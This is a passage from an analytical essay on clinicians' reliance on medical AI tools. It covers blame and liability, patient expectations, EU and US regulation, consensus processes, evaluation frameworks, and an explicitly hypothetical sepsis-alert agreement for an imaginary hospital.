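Clinicians may follow AI more than its reliability justifies if they expect more blame for disagreeing with it. Suppose a radiologist thinks that missing a brain bleed is 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan. She should order the scan whenever the chance of a bleed is above about 1 in 21. In the first US experiment, jurors were nearly 50% more likely to blame a radiologist for missing a bleed that the AI had flagged. If the risk of blame makes a miss after a flag worse for her by the same proportion, she will treat it as about 29 times as bad as an unnecessary scan and order a scan whenever the chance of a bleed is above about 1 in 30.

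A flag should make her think a bleed is more likely, especially if the system is reliable. The change from 1 in 21 to 1 in 30 is unrelated to this, and would affect her decisions even if she had judged the system's reliability perfectly. Patients would then have extra scans because of what a jury might think. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, made this complaint to Penn State, saying that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of the follow-up and everyone pays for it.

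Liability could also discourage clinicians from using AI. A doctor who expects to be blamed for a tool's mistakes might refuse to open it, and if nobody records what it would have advised, a lawyer can't show that she ignored it. Some radiology departments do keep AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, which makes a disagreement easy to find years later. Sánchez supports a proposal that clinicians write down why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system made it. A hospital could learn from those notes where its software fails, but clinicians will probably write less candidly if they expect a lawyer to read them.

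### What patients expect of their clinician

Patients bear the physical harm from all these mistakes and usually can't see how the software contributed. In one UK case, an AI tool produced false diagnoses that entered a patient's record. Fortune (2025) reports that a clinician was supposed to review the tool's output first, but that the practice appeared not to have dealt properly with the errors. Patients rely on this kind of review even though they can't see it and may not know it exists.

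Members of a patient panel that advised Lawton and colleagues expected the clinician to answer for the result. One said that people would always be "looking to blame a person in the end, not a thing". Prostate cancer patients in an earlier study also wanted health professionals to stay accountable. People with long-term conditions in UK primary care wanted their doctors to explain what an AI tool had produced.

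There is more disagreement about whether a doctor has to tell patients about the AI at all. Lawton and colleagues would let the doctor decide, because doctors use many tools without mentioning them and a patient might worry on hearing that the doctor and the software disagreed. But if the disagreement would worry her, that may be because it matters to her decision. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues think their interviews support a patient's right to know. Their position seems stronger for a decision like whether to have a heart pump implanted, where the patient has to weigh the prediction herself, than for software that sorts a radiologist's worklist.

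Patients may also expect doctors to stay closer to standard care than doctors expect of one another. In the chemotherapy study, German physicians thought accepting nonstandard advice from the AI was as reasonable as accepting standard advice, while the German public thought it was less reasonable. A court's medical expert might therefore accept a doctor's decision to follow an unusual recommendation even if it surprised the patient.

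The evidence on patients is thin, and much of it comes from small groups discussing tools that had not been used in their care. It suggests that the public wants conflicting things. The patients in these studies wanted doctors to use their own judgement and take responsibility for it, but the US mock jurors were harder on a doctor whose judgement had differed from the AI's.

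## Who should set the goal, and how they could agree on it

Somebody always decides how far clinicians should rely on a system, even if nobody discusses it, and the patients affected rarely have a say. A hospital that set Epic's first sepsis model to alert at a score of 6 accepted, perhaps without knowing it, that the alerts would miss about two-thirds of cases. A vendor makes the same kind of choice when it picks a default setting, and so does a manager who writes a protocol that calls for fluids after every alert.

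A useful goal has to specify what the system is for, how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, and how many mistakes of each kind people will accept. Regulators could set the goal by law, professions through standards for their members, hospitals through local rules, and vendors through the design of the software. All of them could also negotiate it together with patients.

### What the law asks for

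The best argument for regulators is that they can compel people. A law can force a vendor to publish its error rates, which is why Kerasidou and colleagues want enforceable rules before anyone asks for trust. But a regulator writes one set of rules for thousands of products and can't see what happens at the bedside.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The company can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. The people the hospital assigns to oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system makes recommendations, as decision support does.

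Article 14 doesn't limit how many wrong outputs a clinician may accept or how many correct ones they may reject. It names over-reliance as a danger but not under-reliance, so a system could apparently comply even if nurses habitually ignored its correct alerts. It requires a specific amount of checking only for remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for some medical uses.

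*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this duty to enable awareness and finds that the Act divides responsibility for dealing with the bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Li and colleagues' experiment with warnings suggested that awareness may also be a weak remedy.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to AI in medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The law firm Cobalt says the date moved because the technical standards and the Commission's guidelines weren't ready. The trade group MedTech Europe had recommended a delay. The duties could also change before 2028, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the existing device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to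 the law firm Taylor Wessing.

US law exempts some decision-support software from device rules if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. In guidance of 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends that vendors summarise their validation studies and describe their data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it represents the patients they treat. It also recommends that the software flag missing or corrupted inputs. These recommendations aren't binding, and vendors may meet the review condition in other ways.

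The FDA now states that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails this condition. For example, some software predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a version that predicts long-term risk, but a version that predicts an event within 24 hours remains a regulated device. According to the blog DocNotes, software that detects sepsis from real-time data also remains a regulated device. Software that analyses a medical image is always a device, however much time the doctor has.

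Cooley calls the FDA's concern about automation bias controversial because physicians routinely make urgent decisions and the agency cites only one article, from 2004, to support it. Newer experiments give better evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice. The evidence about urgency is weaker, since the countdown in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment had only a small effect.

The FDA has also relaxed a 2022 rule that required exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. It now intends to tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. A list wasn't obviously safer than a single recommendation for the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study, so the change may not increase over-reliance.

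Neither the EU nor the US sets a target level of trust. The EU's Article 14 sets conditions that make oversight possible, and the US condition concerns what the vendor intends clinicians to do. Software could meet both even if its users approved every output without checking it. A single legal target would be a mistake, because an override rate that suits mammograms could be dangerous for sepsis alerts. It would make more sense for the law to require someone to set a target for each use and publish the results.

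### Professions, hospitals and vendors

Professional bodies know what a competent colleague would do, and courts already ask members of these bodies for that judgement. A standard that told nurses when they may dismiss an alert could also reduce the fear of blame that distorts their decisions. The main weakness is that professions are slow and divided. Misra, Keane and Hogg (2024), in *How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?*, cite a review that found few digital skills in the curricula for 71 postgraduate medical specialties in the UK. They add that it is unclear which professional body is responsible for training in AI.

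Misra and colleagues would divide the training of clinicians into three parts. Medical educators would teach every clinician the basics in a few hours, and vendors would train the users of each product with help from the hospital. A smaller number of clinicians would learn enough to lead projects, often starting two years before a system goes live. They warn that teaching could vary between professions and regions, vendors could overlook local dangers, and companies could hire away the few clinicians with the deepest knowledge.

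Hospitals have the best information, because only they can compare what staff did with what happened to the patients. They also need their own settings, as the tests of Epic's newer sepsis model showed. *When is AI "just another innovation"?* (Nilsen, Hald and Neher, 2026) recommends that hospitals keep monitoring and recalibrating AI, and remove it if necessary, because its performance can decline over time.

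But a hospital that sets its own goal also judges its own performance. It saves money when staff check less, and it may prefer not to look for errors that patients could sue over. A small hospital may have no one who can do the analysis.

Vendors can influence every decision at the moment a clinician makes it. Clinicians can easily forget a hospital policy at three in the morning, but a vendor can build software that blocks scores for patients outside its intended population or prompts the doctor for their own diagnosis first. A vendor can also quietly steer clinicians towards whatever helps it sell the product. Even an honest vendor may not know which limitations matter on a particular ward, as the AI experts interviewed by Mingels and colleagues admitted.

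### Attempts to agree

Patients should have a say in how to weigh a missed case against a needless treatment, because this is partly a question of values and they suffer both kinds of harm. This is the strongest reason for a joint body. The usual weakness of such a body is that people with different interests agree most easily on wording that leaves the difficult choices open. It may also have no power to enforce its decisions.

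The largest process with a detailed public account took place in the United States in 2023. *Toward a responsible future* (Labkoff, Oladimeji and colleagues, 2024) describes how Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the American Medical Informatics Association set up a working group on AI in healthcare. More than 200 people, including clinicians, software developers, lawyers, government experts, ethicists and patients, took part in four webinars and a two-day workshop. A smaller group then met online every week for four months and reached a consensus through repeated rounds of discussion.

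They made four main recommendations:

- Each system should carry a label, similar to a nutrition label, that gives its best use, its training data, its known biases and its limitations.
- Certification should expire after a set time, and developers should validate the system again after an update.
- A national centre should collect reports of harm, as the FDA already does for drugs and devices.
- Clinicians should receive mandatory training for the systems they use.

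These are sensible proposals, and the expiry date is especially useful, because without one a hospital could keep citing tests of a version it no longer uses. But Labkoff and colleagues did not specify acceptable error rates. Fewer people also took part as the work became more specific. The smaller group was the paper's 27 authors, whose affiliations include hospitals, universities, IBM, Microsoft and Pfizer but no patient organisation.

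One stated aim of the process was to identify obstacles to the "trusted use" of AI. Labkoff and colleagues mostly treat trust as something to build. They hope certification will foster it, and they list as a challenge that people lose confidence in a system when they detect its errors. Losing confidence is often the right response, as it was with Epic's first sepsis model. Labkoff and colleagues do mention over-reliance and ask what happens if clinicians trust AI too much, but leave the question for later work.

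The FDA's device centre took up a narrower question when it brought together patients, clinicians, insurers and other payers, vendors and regulators, who agreed on a definition of transparency for AI in medical devices. HealthExec's *Healthcare stakeholders to AI-equipped devices* gives the definition as the degree to which people clearly receive appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic.

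The groups disagreed about what was "appropriate". Patients wanted as much information as they could understand and worried that their doctors and nurses might not understand the software. Clinicians wanted to trust a device "at face value", without reviewing in depth whether it worked for their patients. Payers wanted to monitor how well devices performed in use. Vendors worried about exposing trade secrets and thought their manuals, training and existing relationships were enough.

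The definition didn't specify a level of trust. The clinicians' wish is reasonable only if somebody else has done the in-depth review, so agreeing on what transparency means doesn't settle who has to do it.

The FUTURE-AI guideline, which Lekadir and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2025, had wider international participation. Its 117 contributors from 50 countries included AI researchers, clinicians, ethicists and social scientists. They agreed on six principles for medical AI (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability) and 30 recommendations for putting them into practice. The guideline's stated aim, "trustworthy and deployable" AI, concerns the qualities of the system. Even if a developer followed the guideline closely, a hospital would still have to decide how often nurses should question the system's results.

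People with different interests can therefore agree on what a vendor should disclose and on what makes a system trustworthy. None of these groups agreed on how many mistakes of each kind would be acceptable, perhaps because they discussed medical AI in general. That question is easier to answer for one product on one kind of ward.

### Testing what users do

A group that agrees on acceptable error rates still has to measure the actual rates, which it can't do by testing the software alone. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022) argue in *AI in the hands of imperfect users* that regulators should assess how systems perform when their intended users operate them. Developers usually ask a few evaluators whether an interface is clear and pleasant. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke want trials in realistic settings to find mismatches between a product and its users, such as an alert that works well for a specialist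 with time to think but misleads a tired junior doctor.

They would also test ways of changing users' behaviour. For example, a program that predicts whether a patient will survive for a year might show the physician a few short questions about her reasoning before she acts on its estimate. This is a nudge, a design that steers people towards a choice but leaves them free to make another.

Kostick-Quenet and Gerke think that developers shouldn't decide alone where nudges steer people, and that the right goal will vary between tools. With software that predicts mental illness in teenagers, people may care most about keeping a young person's future open, while with a lung cancer tool they may care more about whether a patient wants to know his prognosis.

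Kostick-Quenet and Gerke assume that almost every tool should encourage more critical reflection. That goal suits a system that clinicians follow too readily. In Penda's clinics, where staff often ignored good advice, a pause for reflection might have given them another chance to dismiss it. The realistic trial that Kostick-Quenet and Gerke propose would help solve this problem by showing whether a nudge makes clinicians reject more wrong advice or more advice of every kind.

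*MDEF-AI*, the 2026 evaluation framework, lists what to measure once a hospital is using a system. Its core is a chain of effects in which the system's features affect how clinicians interact with it, then how they respond, the quality of their decisions and finally patients' safety. Local conditions such as time pressure and training can alter every link. Three feedback loops describe how, over time, clinicians revise their trust, hospitals adjust the system and people lose skills they no longer use.

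The most useful idea in Karraz and Shahin's framework is what they call AI omission trust. A clinician who sees no alert may take this as evidence that the patient is safe, without knowing how many cases the software misses. If the patient then deteriorates, the record shows a missed diagnosis but no sign that the software contributed. In an example about sepsis in an emergency department, Karraz and Shahin suggest measuring how often staff independently recheck vital signs when the software gives no alert. The hospital would track this for a year and also count missed cases among patients poorly represented in the training data.

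Karraz and Shahin claim that making clinicians commit to a judgement first can't prevent this problem, because the extra step begins only when the software flags something. That is true of a ward alert, but a radiologist could record her own reading of every film before she sees any AI output, as some participants in Xu and colleagues' study did. This would cover the films on which the AI finds nothing.

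*MDEF-AI* is based on a review of 52 publications, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. It also doesn't address how much error to accept, which is the decision a joint body would find hardest. A hospital could measure everything on the list and still not know whether dismissing 5% of correct alerts is acceptable.

### An illustration: an agreement for a sepsis alert

The following example agreement uses an imaginary hospital and made-up numbers. The hospital treats 15,000 adults a year on its general wards, and 300 of them develop sepsis. It first runs the software for a year without showing staff the alerts. The software flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have sepsis, and misses the other 100 cases. Staff recognise sepsis in time in 150 of the 200 cases the software flags and in 70 of the 100 it misses.

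A panel of nurses, doctors, managers, former sepsis patients and relatives then meets the vendor. They agree on these terms:

| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| **Intended use** | Adults on general wards, with one named version of the software. Patients with leukaemia are outside the agreement, because the silent run included too few of them |
| **Response to an alert** | A nurse examines the patient within 15 minutes. An alert alone never leads to fluids or antibiotics |
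| **Harm weights** | Delaying treatment for sepsis is ten times as bad as treating a patient who doesn't have it |
| **Wrongful override** | Staff dismiss at most 5% of correct alerts (10 of 200 a year) |
| **Uncaught error after a false alert** | At most 15% of false alerts lead to needless treatment (120 of 800) |
| **Uncaught error when there is no alert** | Staff miss at most 40 of the 100 cases that the software doesn't flag |
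| **Monitoring** | Two physicians from outside the wards review records every quarter and report to a safety committee that includes two patients. The vendor supplies data but has no vote |
| **Pause** | Six or more wrongful overrides in a quarter, or an update that the hospital hasn't tested |
| **Withdrawal** | A year in which total harm is no lower than in the silent run |

None of these terms mentions trust. An advocate of calibrated trust could sign the agreement, and so could Hanhart and Zohar, who think clinicians shouldn't trust outputs at all.

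The limits are based on the silent run. In that year, staff recognised sepsis too late in 80 patients, 50 of whom the software would have flagged. If staff only just meet every limit with the alerts switched on, they will recognise sepsis too late in 50 patients (10 after dismissing a correct alert and 40 without an alert). That is 30 fewer delays but up to 120 more needless treatments. At the agreed weight, one delay counts as much as ten needless treatments, so the alerts prevent harm equal to 300 needless treatments and cause up to 120.

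The panel doesn't have to agree on exactly how much worse a delay is than a needless treatment. At these limits, the alerts do more good than harm as long as a delay is more than four times as bad, so a patient who thinks it is 20 times as bad and a manager who thinks it is 6 times as bad can both accept them. Someone who thinks it is only 3 times as bad would disagree, but the panel could win that person over by allowing fewer than 90 needless treatments, if staff can achieve it.

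The limit for silent cases allows ten more misses than occurred in the silent run, because some staff will probably watch unflagged patients less closely. If staff missed 58 of these cases instead of 30, the extra delays would cancel the alerts' entire benefit, even if they met the other limits.

These missed cases are also the hardest to count. Only 100 of the 14,000 unflagged patients have sepsis, so a random sample of 500 of their records would contain three or four such cases. The reviewers should instead concentrate on unflagged patients who later received antibiotics, moved to intensive care or died.

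The pause takes effect at six wrongful overrides in a quarter so that chance alone rarely triggers it. The hospital expects about 50 correct alerts a quarter. If staff dismissed 5% of them, there would be two or three wrongful overrides on average, and six or more in only about one quarter in 25. If the true rate had risen to 15%, the pause would take effect in nearly four out of five quarters. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner, but it would also switch off a useful system more often when the rate had not risen.

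The hospital has to pay for the examinations, which would take about 167 hours a year at ten minutes each. It should also let a nurse dismiss an alert without a physician's permission if she records why, and leave how often she overrides alerts out of her appraisal. Otherwise nurses like Melissa Beebe will keep following alerts they think are wrong, and the committee will wrongly assume that they agree with them.

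This alert would still need FDA review in the United States, and a regulator could require the hospital to publish its results. The vendor would have to let a customer switch off its product under rules fixed in advance. It might agree because the same rules protect it from losing the contract over one week of poor results.

The comparison with the silent run has a flaw, because other changes on the wards since then, such as a new antibiotic policy or a shortage of nurses, could make the alerts look better or worse than they are. The hospital could instead switch on the alerts one ward at a time, in random order, and compare wards that have them with wards still waiting.
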